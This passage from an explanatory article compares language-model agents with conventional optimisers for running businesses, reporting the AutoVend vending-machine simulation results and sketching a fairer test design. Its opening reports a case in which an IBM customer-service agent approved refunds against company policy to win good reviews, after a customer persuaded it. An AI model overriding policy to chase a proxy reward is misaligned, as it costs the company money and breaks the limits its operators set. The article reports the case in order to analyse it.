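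CNBC's March 2026 report, which also covers the drinks maker, describes a possible case from a working system. As Știrile ProTV retells it, IBM discovered a customer-service agent that had begun to approve refunds against company policy because they brought good reviews. Future Humanism, a weaker source, adds that the behaviour began after a customer talked the agent into a refund and then left a positive review.

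Whether this was goal drift depends on the agent's instructions. If the company had told it to earn good reviews, the objective was flawed from the start and the agent exploited it. If its task was only to apply the refund policy, it replaced that goal with another. The retellings do not include the number of refunds the agent approved or their cost.

Agents could in principle reduce objective drift, because a manager can tell them in plain language that late orders now matter more than shipping costs. But the agent then has to work out whether the person giving an instruction is allowed to change its priorities, as a manager might be and a customer would not. With a conventional optimiser, only people with access to its settings can change the objective.

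### Agents against an ordering rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with a conventional rule-based system. Each managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The machines stood at sites such as factories, campuses and offices and shared one warehouse. Orders took about three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers based demand on the sales records of a real vending company.

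The rule-based system set its stock targets from the last 30 days of demand, allowing for deliveries and outstanding orders. It restocked the machines weekly and adjusted prices by trying small changes. The agents made the same kinds of decisions through software tools, and each had three runs.

| | Average final assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation between runs | Compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
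| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | +47% |
| Rule-based system | 211 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | −30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | −37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | −51% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | −57% |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs, while the other agents beat it in none of their twelve. An agent can therefore outperform a sensible conventional method, but choosing one at random would probably have been a bad decision.

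GPT-6.1 Sol may have beaten the rule partly because it kept its machines fuller, so the result is not evidence that it won by adapting. Fuller machines attract more customers in this simulation, and GPT-6.1 Sol's were 89% full on average, compared with 65% for the rule's. A rule that allowed for this effect might have closed part of the gap. Keeping machines full was not enough to beat the rule, since DeepSeek's were 82% full and it earned less.

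The agents were also less consistent. Their results varied by 11% to 46% between runs that used the same random seed to generate demand, whereas the rule's results varied by only about 1% when the seed changed. These figures are rough because there were only three runs each, but the difference is large.

Some of the agents' mistakes resembled those of an outdated optimiser. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when only three units were left in the warehouse. It corrected the error, then tried the same four impossible transfers five days later. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, although some of them did not sell in that time. It ordered another 80 units of one such product when more than 2,000 were already in the warehouse.

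Shi and colleagues found little sign that the agents improved with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on. They caution that weather, holidays and stock levels also differed between the two periods, so the slowdown does not prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

### What a direct test would need

Neither of the two newer simulations directly tests whether language-model agents adapt better than a conventional optimiser when conditions change. *Vending-Bench 2* has disruptions, but Epoch AI describes only a human estimate for comparison. *AutoVend* includes a conventional system, but its changes are mostly ordinary variation in weather, holidays and random demand. No supplier becomes permanently slower partway through, and no machine loses capacity.

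A direct test would give an agent and a conventional optimiser the same simulated business, then change one condition without warning. A supplier's lead time might double, a fifth of the staff might stay at home for two weeks, or a machine might lose a third of its capacity. Researchers would then measure how far each system falls short of the best possible result under the new conditions.

The test should also distinguish between responding to an announced change and detecting an unannounced one. In some runs a message would announce the change, and in others the change would show only in late deliveries or missed output. Runs with no change are just as important, because an agent that constantly revises its plans would do well in a crisis but badly in a normal month.

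| | Conditions change | Conditions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A message reports a change | Can the system use true news? | Does it act on a false report? |
| No message arrives | Can it detect the change from results? | Does it revise a good plan needlessly? |

A fair comparison also requires updating the conventional optimiser. If a supplier emailed a new lead time to a real company, somebody would enter it into the optimiser, perhaps a day later. If the test gives the email to the agent and nobody updates the optimiser, the test will overstate the agent's advantage.

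Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If an agent abandons its task in one run out of 20, the chance of never seeing this problem is 77% in five runs and 5% in 60. Such failures can decide whether the agent is worth using. Suppose it saves a shop 2,800 whenever a supplier's lead time changes, but fails badly in one week out of 100, losing the shop 5,000 each time. The failures cost 50 a week on average, so the agent pays for itself only if lead times change more than once every 56 weeks.

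The test should also include a combination of the two systems. The agent would read messages, phone suppliers and correct inputs such as the lead time, and the optimiser would calculate the orders. The car-parts buyers who raised profit by correcting demand forecasts worked with their software in much the same way. The agent's corrections would still need to be checked, because the optimiser would calculate orders from whatever lead time it was given, even a wrong one.
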